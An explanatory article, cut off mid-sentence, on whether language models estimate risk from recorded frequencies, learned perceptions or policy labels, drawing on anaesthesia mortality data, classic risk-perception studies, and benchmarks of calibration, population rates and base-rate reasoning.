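# Do language models estimate risk from statistics, or repeat learned perceptions and policy labels?

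## What estimating a risk involves and how else a model can reach a number

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind, and people ask them how dangerous a medicine, neighbourhood, trip abroad or operation is. Developers also build the models into tools that sort patients or requests by danger. The answer is often a number or a grade. It may reflect recorded frequencies, or it may reproduce the way people write about the danger or the official category it falls under. The answer rarely shows which of these produced it. This matters to anyone who wants to act on the answer, because reputations and official categories sometimes differ from the recorded frequencies.

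Risk, in the sense that people can check against records, is the probability of a stated harm for a stated exposure, such as one trip or one year. Severity is a separate measure of how bad the harm is, so a twisted ankle and a death can have the same risk.

### What a statistical answer needs

One example is the question of how dangerous a general anaesthetic is. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' patient leaflet *Risks and side effects* (November 2024 edition) reports that, per 100,000 people, one died because of the anaesthetic, one died of a cardiac arrest during or just after surgery, and 14 died of complications of the surgery.

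To get figures like these, researchers had to count both the harms and the exposure, the unit that the risk is spread over (here, a person having an operation). They also had to choose a reference class, the group of cases that the counts come from. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in that group, before taking into account anything about the particular patient.

The choice of reference class can greatly change a risk estimate. According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' companion page, *Risks associated with general anaesthesia*, the people in the underlying studies usually had routine surgery, were a healthy weight and had no specific health conditions. An eighty-year-old having an emergency bowel operation belongs to a different class, and so does a child. Even "a child" is too broad a class. The College's *Death or brain damage* (2019) puts a child's risk of dying from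 a general anaesthetic at around 1 in 40,000, but at probably less than 1 in 100,000 if the child is healthy and the operation is not an emergency.

Hospital studies show how much further the answer can move. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* covers 55,002 consecutive patients at one teaching hospital over eight years, 88 of whom died in the operating theatre or the recovery room. *Intraoperative and Anesthesia-Related Cardiac Arrest and Its Mortality in Older Patients* separates the deaths that anaesthesia caused from the rest, and the rest made up 95.5% of deaths during anaesthesia. *Distribution and outcomes of paediatric anaesthesia services in Sweden* deals with children, and *General anaesthesia related mortality in a limited resource settings region* with 921 patients at two hospitals in Butembo, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 83 died. On a common scale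 the results look like this:

| Patients | Deaths counted | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly healthy people, routine surgery (the College's figure) | Due to the anaesthetic | 10 |
| Older patients, one teaching hospital | Related to anaesthesia | 163 |
| Children, Sweden | Any cause, within 24 hours | 660 |
| Children, Sweden | Any cause, within 30 days | 1,470 |
| All patients, one teaching hospital | Any cause, in theatre or recovery room | 1,600 |
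| Newborns, Sweden | Any cause, within 30 days | 28,600 |
| Patients at two hospitals in Butembo | Any cause, after surgery under general anaesthetic | 90,000 |

The bottom figure is 9,000 times the top one, and a careless reader could cite either as "the risk of a general anaesthetic". Much of the gap comes from differences in the harm being measured, since some rows include every death around an operation and others only deaths that the anaesthetic caused. The length of follow-up also matters, as the Swedish children's rate more than doubles when the researchers count for a month instead of a day.

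A base rate can also be correct and still mislead. In the Swedish data, 15.1 children died within 24 hours per 10,000 anaesthetics at specialist paediatric hospitals, compared with 0.3 at district hospitals. This is probably because the sickest children go to the specialist hospitals. Babies under three months made up 9.1% of the patients but 54% of the deaths within 24 hours, more than a third of deaths were associated with heart surgery or heart catheterisation, and most newborn deaths occurred in the paediatric and university hospitals. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that a given child is fifty times safer in a district hospital.

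A one-in-a-million chance of death is called a micromort, a term the engineer Ronald Howard coined in 1980, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*. The article puts a marathon at seven micromorts and a general anaesthetic at ten. Ten micromorts is 1 in 100,000, which matches the College's figure for deaths due to the anaesthetic.

A micromort figure means little without a unit of exposure, such as one outing or one person-year. Suppose 100,000 people each go on 20 outings in a year, for a total of 2 million outings, and 20 people die. The risk per outing is 20 divided by 2,000,000, or 10 micromorts. The risk per person per year is 20 divided by 100,000, or 200 micromorts. Both figures describe the same deaths. If a model answers "about 200 in a million" without giving the unit, nobody can mark the answer right or wrong. A test question that omits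 the unit creates the same problem.

### Four routes to a number

When a chatbot puts the risk of an anaesthetic at 1 in 100,000, it may simply be repeating a figure it learned in training. That figure appears in patient leaflets and magazine articles, the kind of text developers collect to train models. Repeating it gives a good answer for the patients the leaflet's figure covers, but a very bad one for a newborn.

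A model can instead calculate the risk. Given 88 deaths among 55,002 patients, it can divide deaths by patients to get 16 per 10,000, even if that figure never appeared in print. Given more facts about a patient, it can adjust this base rate, for which Bayes' rule is the standard formula.

A model can also answer from learned perception, which is a tendency to rate something as dangerous or safe because of how people write about it, regardless of how often harm is recorded. For example, people write more about the fear of not waking up from an operation than about the blood clots and infections that can follow one.

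The remaining way to reach a number is through a policy label, an official or written category attached to a thing, such as a drug's legal schedule or a country's warning level. In anaesthesia, one such label is the ASA physical status, a grade of general health that anaesthetists give a patient before an operation. A model could turn "high grade" into "high risk" without using any figures.

These routes usually lead to similar numbers, because authorities tend to restrict things that hurt people, journalists tend to write about them, and statisticians count them. In the study of older patients, for example, the ASA physical status grade predicted cardiac arrest and death during surgery, and no patient in the two healthiest grades had a cardiac arrest that the researchers attributed to anaesthesia. A model that used only the grade would do well on those patients, but its success wouldn't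 show whether it had any grasp of frequencies.

So a test can distinguish the routes only when they lead to different answers. Researchers can look for cases where this happens naturally, such as a widely feared cause of death that kills very few people. They can put invented counts into the question, which should change the answer only if the model calculates it. Or they can change the label while keeping the record the same. A correct answer about a real risk could still come from either recall or calculation, which matters less for a common question than for one about an unusual patient whose risk nobody has published.

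A single model can reach different answers by different routes. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), which proposes a way to make models abstain when their lines of reasoning conflict, includes a worked example about a claim on deaths in the United Kingdom. The model answered that the record refuted the claim when it reasoned from provisional death statistics, but that there was not enough evidence when it reasoned from figures in the media. This single example does not show how common such conflicts are.

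### How people judge the same risks

Psychologists studied this question in people long before anyone could test it on a chatbot. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters to compare pairs drawn from 41 causes of death in the United States. For each pair, participants judged which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely it was.

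Stroke then killed 85% more people than all accidents together. Only 20% of the students picked stroke as the more frequent cause of death, and on average they judged accidents to be 25 times as frequent. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. But people generally identified the more frequent cause when it was at least twice as common.

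In another experiment, students estimated yearly deaths directly. The researchers gave each group one true figure, either about 50,000 motor vehicle deaths or about 1,000 electrocutions. The group given the motor vehicle figure estimated 379 deaths from botulism, which killed about two people a year, and 25,900 from heart disease, which killed 738,000. The starting figure also affected the estimates, which were higher in this group for 34 of the 41 causes. A sample number in a question to a language model may affect its answer in the same way.

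Lichtenstein and colleagues found two separate distortions in these answers. The first was compression, in which people overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones. The second was that people overestimated some causes, such as floods and tornadoes, and underestimated others, such as diabetes and asthma, relative to causes with the same true frequency. The second distortion is more informative for research on models. Any unsure estimator will tend to shrink its answers towards the middle, regardless of news coverage, but that doesn't explain why tornadoes in particular are overestimated.

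The researchers' explanation was availability, the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They went through 184 days of a local paper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*. It reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was more common. The students also judged homicide to be more common. The paper reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer.

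Textbooks have repeated the result ever since, often adding that the press distorts people's sense of risk, a claim with weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates. He compared how the causes ranked by true frequency, coverage and estimate. Coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates did so only in the original American data. Across the three datasets, the evidence favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes in people's estimates, by a factor of about seven. The number of deaths people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates.

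People may correct for skewed newspaper coverage by drawing on deaths in their own social circle, but a language model has no such circle. It learns from text, some of which is skewed in the way that Pachur confirmed. That text also includes mortality tables, which few of the students in Oregon had probably read. The human studies therefore provide a pattern to look for in models, but no good reason to assume it is there.

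People also mean more by danger than how often harm occurs. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviewed surveys in which people rated the riskiness of many activities and technologies. People saw more risk in hazards they dreaded, such as those that seemed uncontrollable or catastrophic, and in hazards that were new or unfamiliar. Someone who rates nuclear power as riskier than driving may know which kills more people each year but be rating severity or control instead. The same ambiguity affects tests of models. A model asked "How dangerous is this, from 1 to 10?" can reasonably answer with a perception, so errors are easier to identify when the question is about frequency, such as "How many people per million die of this in a year?"

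### What training could put into a model

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage could affect its risk judgements differently. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection. A model trained only in this way is called a base model. Pretraining rewards the model for matching what people wrote. If the collection resembled the Eugene newspaper, with more than nine homicide deaths for every suicide, a model that predicted it well would have absorbed that ratio in some form. The collection also contains official statistics, which the model may reproduce when a question is worded like a line from a statistical yearbook but not when it is worded like a headline.

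The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model to follow requests and behave as they want, using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers. This training also teaches the model caution. If raters preferred answers that warned about illegal drugs, the model may have learned to link illegality with danger more strongly than the death figures justify. If they gave low ratings to answers that downplayed a danger, the model's risk estimates may have risen in general. Written safety rules can have the same effect, since they sort topics into categories and attach a response to each.

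Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version can help show where a distortion arose. If the base model already ranks homicide above suicide, tuning did not introduce the error. The comparison is imperfect because a base model often continues a question with more questions instead of answering it, so researchers have to rewrite the question as a text whose natural continuation is a number.

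### Two ways of reading a probability

A model's stated probability is the figure it writes when a researcher asks for one, such as "about 1 in 100,000" or "10%". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected stated probabilities from 241 models for a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Such a catastrophe has no past cases to count, so the models could not recall a recorded rate or divide deaths by exposure.

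The other reading uses the probabilities behind the written answer. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or fragment of text, and the software then picks one. Suppose the question is whether a healthy patient will die of the anaesthetic, yes or no, and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.98 and "yes" 0.01. A researcher can take "yes" as a share of the two probabilities, about 1%, as the model's estimate. If asked for a number, the same model might write 1 in 100,000, a thousand times less.

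The two readings differ because they measure different things. A token probability reflects how likely the model is to write a word in a given place, which depends on phrasing and habit as well as on the facts. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has usually stated its conclusion before it reaches the final "no", so the token probability may be close to 1 however doubtful the reasoning was. With or without written reasoning, the method doesn't work for very rare harms, because an error of 0.01 in the probability of "yes" is 1,000 times as large as a true risk of 1 in 100,000.

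Stated probabilities also have faults. People favour round numbers in writing, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. The model may also give a different number when asked the same question again, so careful researchers ask many times. Stated probabilities are still the only option when a provider does not give users access to token probabilities, and they are what an ordinary user sees.

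### Calibration and ranking accuracy

Researchers can judge the number by two standards, however they read it. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a model gives each of a group of cases a 20% risk, the event should occur in one in five of them. Ranking accuracy depends only on whether riskier cases get higher scores, even if the numbers themselves are wrong.

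Suppose a model's estimates are always half the true risk. For three operations with true risks of 10, 160 and 1,600 micromorts, it gives 5, 80 and 800. These estimates rank the operations correctly, so a surgeon choosing the safest one would make the same choice as with the true figures. But a patient using them to decide whether a minor complaint justifies an operation at all would underestimate the risk.

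Conversely, a model can be well calibrated but unable to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If it gave every patient at the teaching hospital in *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* a risk of 16 per 10,000, it would be perfectly calibrated on those patients as a group, because that was their actual death rate. But it would not distinguish babies under one year and patients over 50, who had the highest death rates, from the other patients.

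Calibration is hard to check against outcomes when the harm is rare. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, about half a death would be expected among those 55,002 patients. To test an estimate that small, researchers have to compare it with a published rate and accept the reference class the publisher used. For common outcomes, such as hospital readmission, they can compare the model's estimates with the number of cases that occur.

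Ranking scores also need care because a high score is easy to get when the true frequencies vary widely. In the 1978 study, the students' average estimates correlated with the true frequencies at about 0.9 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect fit, even though the students put heart disease at a small fraction of its real toll. Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out that the true frequencies differed by a factor of more than 800,000, so anyone who could make the roughest distinctions, such as botulism against all cancers, would score highly. The same applies to a language model tested on a list that runs from vitamin poisoning to heart disease. A list of causes with similar death tolls but very different reputations is a much harder test and a better guide to which route the model took.

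## Tests against official statistics: which base rates models know

Government agencies collect statistics on many of the things people ask language models about, such as how many adults have diabetes, smoke or lack health insurance. Researchers can therefore ask a model for one of these figures and compare its answer with the official one. The question has to name the group and the period.

Most suitable datasets are general surveys, so the evidence covers incomes, jobs and illnesses far more than injuries or deaths. This evidence still matters for questions about danger, because if a model is badly wrong about how common diabetes is at a given age, there is little reason to trust its figure for a rarer harm.

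### Turning a census record into a question

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduces folktexts, a software package that turns census records into questions. The records are anonymous answers from about 3.2 million people in the American Community Survey. In the main task, a model uses ten facts about a person, including age, sex, race and place of birth, to judge whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year.

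The prompt first states that the data describe a respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents, which sets the reference class. It then describes the person in a list of short lines, for example as male and 50 years old. It ends with the survey's question about income and two lettered answers, below $50,000 and above it.

The researchers then divide the token probability of the letter for "above" by the combined probability of both letters. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers also ask with the answers swapped and average the results. They call this number a risk score, although the outcome here is a good income and not a harm. In a second version of the test, they ask the model for the probability directly and use its answer as the score.

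Two people with the same ten facts can earn different amounts, so a model can't do well by being certain about everyone. To measure calibration, the researchers sort people into ten bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share who earned more than $50,000. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more people. An error of 0.20 means that the scores are off by 20 percentage points on average. They measure ranking accuracy as the chance that a random high earner gets a higher score than a random low earner, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking.

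### What 17 models did in 2024

Cruz and colleagues tested eight base models, the instruction-tuned version of each, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on 160,000 records. For comparison they trained two conventional statistical methods on 1.5 million other records. These were logistic regression, which adds up the facts in a simple weighted formula, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Some of the results were:

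| Model | Calibration error, multiple choice | Calibration error, stated probability | Ranking accuracy, multiple choice | Ranking accuracy, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (instruction-tuned) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
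| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2B, base | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | – | 0.79 | – |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | – |

Without any training on the task, most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, but their multiple-choice scores were badly calibrated. The base version of Gemma 2B, one of the two smallest models, had the lowest calibration error on these scores, but it could barely tell high earners from low earners.

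The base models overstated uncertainty, giving nearly everyone a score close to 0.5, while the instruction-tuned models were overconfident and often gave scores near 0 or 1. Instruction tuning left Llama 3 70B's ranking accuracy at 0.86 but changed the model from slightly underconfident (by 0.07 on average) to strongly overconfident (by 0.22).

In another experiment, the researchers gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's race and place of birth, then added two more facts at a time. Race and birthplace are weak predictors of income, so a calibrated model should give most people a score close to the base rate. Both the base and the tuned version were less confident when they had fewer facts, but across the whole experiment the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base version and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the tuned one.

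Asking models to state a probability removed much of the overconfidence. On the income task, it reduced calibration error in eight of the nine instruction-tuned models, usually with a small loss of ranking accuracy. Results were mixed for the base models. So a tuned model's choice between two answers can leave out information about frequency that the model gives when asked for a number. This matters for software that treats the probability of "yes" as a measure of danger.

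The other four tasks covered employment, public health insurance, changes of address and travel time to work. At least one model was well calibrated on each task, but the model varied by task, so a good result on income doesn't mean a model's figures on health insurance are reliable.

Errors could also depend on race. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people on average 0.17 lower than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. A stereotype in the training text could produce such a gap, but this result doesn't establish learned perception as the cause, because most of the other models showed no gap as large and some base models scored Black people higher than Asian people.

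### Good ranking with the wrong base rate

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, extended folktexts beyond census data. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, in fields including medicine, finance and transport. On the datasets' main tasks, GPT-4o mini had a median ranking accuracy of 0.72 and a median calibration error of 0.24.

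On many tasks, a model's scores were too high or too low across the whole range, but the order of the cases was still largely right. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models could often identify which facts go with an outcome but had trouble matching its base rate, meaning how common the outcome is. A user who knows the true base rate could correct much of this error by shifting all the scores, but a user who asks the model because they don't have the base rate cannot.

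A model's success on one question was also a poor guide to its success on another. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's ranking accuracy was between datasets, and the rest was between questions about the same dataset. Adjusting for how hard each question was for any method raised the between-dataset share to 53%. Models' own predictions of their accuracy were comparatively unreliable.

### Rates of illness, drug use and insurance

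In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models have the right rates for groups, which individual predictions show only indirectly. They used ten official or academic US datasets covering health, medical spending, drug use, household finances, political views, education, work and arrests. From these they built 75 tasks on rates by one characteristic, such as diabetes by age or stroke by state. Another 94 tasks combined two to five characteristics, such as high blood pressure by age, education, sex, race and income.

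A model scores 100 on a task if its rates are statistically indistinguishable from the official ones. It scores 0 if it does no better than a strategy that needs almost no knowledge, such as splitting the probability evenly among the answers or, for yes-or-no outcomes, giving the less common answer a probability of zero for everyone.

The second strategy is hard to beat when an outcome is uncommon. Suppose an illness affects 15% of the older half of a population and 5% of the younger half. A model that estimates 30% and 10% gets the order and the ratio right, but it misses by 15 points and 5 points, an average of 10. Guessing 0% for both halves also misses by an average of 10 points, so the model scores 0. Giving both halves the overall rate of 10% misses by only 5 points and scores 50. A model can therefore rank groups correctly and still score low on this benchmark.

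The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 22 out of 100 on the single-characteristic tasks and 17 on the combined ones. The scores were low partly because the researchers asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and read the answers from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". When they instead asked the models to choose from ranges of probability, Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 17 to 33 on the combined tasks and Meta's Llama 3 70B from 7 to 27, although the smaller Llama 3 8B did worse.

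OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a subset of 63 combined tasks. But neither beat a method that gives every group the overall national rate, which averages 46 on the full set of combined tasks. This method takes the national rate from the dataset itself, so it starts with information that a model has to supply. Even so, someone using either model would have had more accurate rates by looking up one national figure and ignoring everything about the person.

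The researchers also let GPT-4.1 search the web on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all 11 again. They don't explain why, but search may help little when nobody has published a rate for the exact combination of characteristics.

Two features of the benchmark limit what it can show about danger. Its ranges are five percentage points wide, so a model can express a rate below 5% only as 0 or 2.5%, which is too coarse for a harm that affects one person in 100,000. The official record can also measure something other than the risk in question. The arrest data, for instance, count people who were arrested, who may not be the people who committed offences.

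### Why rates are hard to learn from text

Plečko and colleagues use their results to dispute a 2024 claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that humanity had found a universal way to approximate distributions. Their argument starts from the curse of dimensionality, the statistical problem that the number of examples needed to approximate a distribution grows very quickly with the number of characteristics.

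In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone showed that when someone estimates an unknown smooth relationship from n examples and d characteristics, the error shrinks at best in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)). At that rate, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples with one characteristic and 128 times as many with five. There is plenty of text about diabetes in general but little about diabetes among people of a particular age, income, education, sex and race.

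The researchers' own scores don't clearly confirm this explanation. Models did worse on combined tasks than on single ones, but their scores on combined tasks didn't fall steadily as the number of characteristics rose. The researchers suggest they had too few tasks at each level to see the pattern. Stone's result also assumes very little about the relationship, so a model may need fewer examples than it implies if the model has picked up regularities such as diabetes becoming more common with age.

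Reporting bias also makes frequencies in text inaccurate, regardless of the number of characteristics. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes this bias as writers' tendency to leave ordinary events unstated and discuss unusual ones at length.

To test whether training on text with the right proportions would help, Plečko and colleagues generated 2,500 short stories about people sampled from the national drug survey and trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on them. When then asked for probabilities, Llama improved on six of the ten single-characteristic tasks and Mistral on three. Neither scored above 0 on any of the 33 combined tasks. But 2,500 stories contain few people with any given combination of traits, so the experiment is weak evidence about what models could learn from a much larger collection.

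### Estimates that no published table contains

A model might do well on common statistics by repeating a published table. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, tried to prevent this by calculating figures that nobody was likely to have published. They took a US health survey, a database of company finances and a set of job advertisements, and filtered each by up to three randomly chosen conditions. For example, a model might have to estimate the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above some level. The benchmark has 178 questions, including some about whole populations.

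The models had to give a range of possible values and a probability for each part of it. The researchers compared the middle of this range with an estimate from a small random sample of the real data. On the health questions, o4-mini came closer to the truth than a sample of five people 74% of the time, but it beat a sample of 30 only 38% of the time. On salaries, it lost to a sample of five more often than it won. Most models' average error across all questions was no smaller than that of a five-case sample.

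Five people are enough to give a rough idea of an average such as weight, so that result is not as bad as it sounds. Combining the model's estimate with real data also usually worked better than using the data alone. For a rare harm, though, a sample of five would nearly always contain no cases, so the benchmark's health questions can't show how well a model would estimate a risk of 1 in 100,000.

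All the model families tended to overestimate. If a model's uncertainty is right, the true value should fall in the lowest quarter of its range a quarter of the time, but it fell there more often in all three domains. The models also tended to overestimate salaries and company funding, so caution about danger can't be the whole explanation. Changing the instructions and settings made no important difference.

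*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tests rough numerical estimation and finds that models are overconfident in their estimates. The models gave ranges with a stated 99% chance of containing the right number, but only about 65% of the ranges contained it.

### Results from 2026

The folktexts results cover models that developers have since replaced, and the tests of newer models use other tasks. Some of these tests show progress. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the calibration error of Google's Gemini Pro models fell from 0.198 for version 2.5 to 0.086 for the 3.1 preview, and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet fell from 0.169 for version 4 to 0.096 for version 4.6. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still had an error of 0.344. This benchmark measures how accurately a model estimates the chance that its own answer is right, rather than how often something happens in a population.

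Models do less well on tests based on population surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares four models with a lookup table that predicts a person's survey answers from basic demographic facts. On the US General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model tied with it. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, every model did 14 to 22 percentage points worse than the table when asked for a single answer. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compares models with a baseline that predicts the average survey result for every group. Models were more accurate than this baseline in only seven of 164 combinations tested.

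In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), GPT and Gemini models generated health survey data for Colorado and Mississippi that was close to the real distributions overall. The models correctly made Colorado the healthier state but slightly exaggerated its advantage, perhaps because they relied partly on the states' reputations. They also significantly underestimated the share of people without health insurance, an error that checking only the overall fit would miss.

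### The missing test on deaths and accidents

The most direct test would ask models how many people die from various causes, or from activities such as motorcycling and skiing, and score the answers against mortality or accident statistics. No published study appears to have done this, or to have repeated with language models the 1978 experiment in which Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to compare causes of death.

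Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* compares US deaths with news coverage. Heart disease, the country's leading cause of death, received 2.8% of the *New York Times*'s mentions of the causes in the comparison, while accidents received 9.7%. Researchers could add a model's estimates to these figures and test whether its errors follow the coverage, much as Pachur did for people.

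*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) makes a similar three-way comparison for illness, between GPT-4's estimates of how diseases are distributed among racial groups, the real distribution, and how often each group appears near the disease in online text. Hispanic people appeared near tuberculosis much less often than either the real figures or GPT-4's estimate would suggest, so in this case the model did not simply copy how often writers mentioned the group. One disease is too little to settle the question, but this comparison can distinguish an estimate that follows the text from one that follows the real figures, which an accuracy score alone can't.

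*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) is the nearest thing to a mortality test. It had models rate locations around the world on measures including infant mortality, then compared the resulting ranking with real data. The models ranked many regions correctly but put parts of South and South-East Asia too low for infant mortality. The errors clustered by region, so they were not random. The test did not cover causes of death or the risk of any activity.

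### What a correct figure can prove

A model may give a correct figure because it has memorised it. The models Plečko and colleagues tested did best on four of the ten datasets, and the agencies behind three of these four publish the exact tables online. Renda and colleagues combined characteristics at random, which makes direct copying unlikely, but a model may still have seen a closely related figure.

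A model may not use a relevant figure when it rates a danger, even if it derived that figure itself. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* reports that models consistently rated locations in Africa and India too low for population density, yet could give the populations of those areas when asked for the numbers. Similarly, a model might give the right death rate for an operation and still rate the operation's danger by its reputation. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same model for both and check whether the danger rating follows the death rate.

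## Reasoning experiments: how models use a base rate they are given

To estimate the risk in a particular case, a model has to combine how common the harm is with the facts of that case. Psychologists have long tested this skill by giving people short problems with one correct numerical answer, and researchers now give similar problems to language models.

### Bayes' rule and the medical test

Suppose 1% of a group of people have a disease. A test gives a positive result for 90% of those who have it and for 9% of those who don't. If someone from the group tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

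The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is easiest to work out by counting. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 891 test positive. So 90 of the 981 people who test positive have the disease, or about 9%.

Bayes' rule puts this calculation into a formula, in which P(disease | positive) means the probability of disease given a positive result:

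P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) ÷ [P(positive | disease) × P(disease) + P(positive | no disease) × P(no disease)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.90 × 0.01 ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99), or about 0.092. Statisticians call the probability before the test the prior, which here is the base rate, and the probability after the test the posterior.

The rule is shorter when written with odds. Before the test, the odds of disease are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as common among people with the disease as among people without it, so it multiplies the odds by ten. The new odds are 10 to 99, which is again a probability of about 9%.

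People often answer 90% instead. They take the test's detection rate as the answer and ignore how rare the disease is, an error that psychologists call base-rate neglect. It has the same effect as assuming that half the group has the disease, as the last row of this table shows:

| Share of the group with the disease | Correct chance of disease after a positive result | Answer that neglects the base rate |
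|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | About 90% |
| 1% | 9% | About 90% |
| 10% | 53% | About 90% |
| 50% | 91% | About 90% |

Neglect does the most damage when the harm is rare, which is the usual case in questions about danger.

### Familiar problems and altered ones

The medical test problem appears in many textbooks, often with these or similar numbers, so a model may answer 9% from memory. If the share of people with the disease is changed to 10%, the correct answer becomes 53%, but a model answering from memory would still say 9%. A model that neglects the base rate will answer about 90% in both versions.

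In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people change their judgments when the base rate changes. They told one group that a personality sketch came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group that the numbers were reversed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the sketch described an engineer should have been more than five times as high in the first group. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, because they judged mainly by how much the sketch sounded like an engineer.

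*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) labels the Linda problem "base-rate neglect," but the problem doesn't test whether a model uses a base rate. It describes Linda as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, then asks which is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The question gives no figure for how many women are bank tellers or feminists, and a model can answer correctly without one. The problem is also one of the best known in psychology, so a model may have read the solution many times.

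Altering a familiar problem can show whether a model has learned only the familiar version. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that language models failed trivially altered versions of well-known puzzles about what other people believe. Those models are now old and the puzzles did not involve base rates, but the same method is easy to apply to the medical test.

### A benchmark that includes base-rate neglect

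*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured base-rate neglect along with other errors of judgement. Its questions come from a collection of 30,000 that Malberg and colleagues published in 2024. Each question has two versions, one with a feature that might mislead the model and one without. The model answers both on a scale from 0% to 100%, and the difference between the two answers measures the feature's effect.

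The average shift was 4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7 for Qwen 2.5 72B. These shifts are small compared with the medical test, where neglecting the base rate moves the answer by about 80 points. But the averages can't show how often the models neglected a base rate, because large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out and the figures also cover three other biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy.

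Instructions meant to reduce bias lowered the accuracy of these judgements by 4.4%. The same approach worked well against a simpler fault, the models' tendency to choose whichever option came first.

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases by changing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They measured how the activations differed between an instruction that encouraged a bias and one that discouraged it, then subtracted that difference while the model was answering. This reduced their measure of judgement bias by 27.9% on average in Llama and Qwen. But Qwen's scores on unrelated tests fell by up to 19 points, and changing the activations in random directions reduced the bias almost as much.

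The wording of the instruction against judgement bias is also a problem for base rates. It told the model that earlier examples of similar situations "do not reliably predict future performance". This is bad advice for a question about risk, because a base rate is calculated from a reference class of similar cases.

None of the three models was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Huang and colleagues leave such models to future work. They cite a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4, an older model, neglected base rates about as often as people do.

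### Doctors, nurses and a base rate from the model itself

Outside textbook problems, a model may not be told the base rate. Vitali and Banaji (2026) studied this situation in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, using five experiments with 48 conditions and over 5,000 trials. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since superseded, and compared them with people whom Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji tested in 2019.

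In the main reasoning experiment, researchers give the model a scenario in which a man and a woman work at the same American hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. The researchers then tell it that the man, or in other trials the woman, recently performed surgery, and it estimates the chance again. It also states what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The researchers put the model's figures into Bayes' rule and compare the result with its second estimate.

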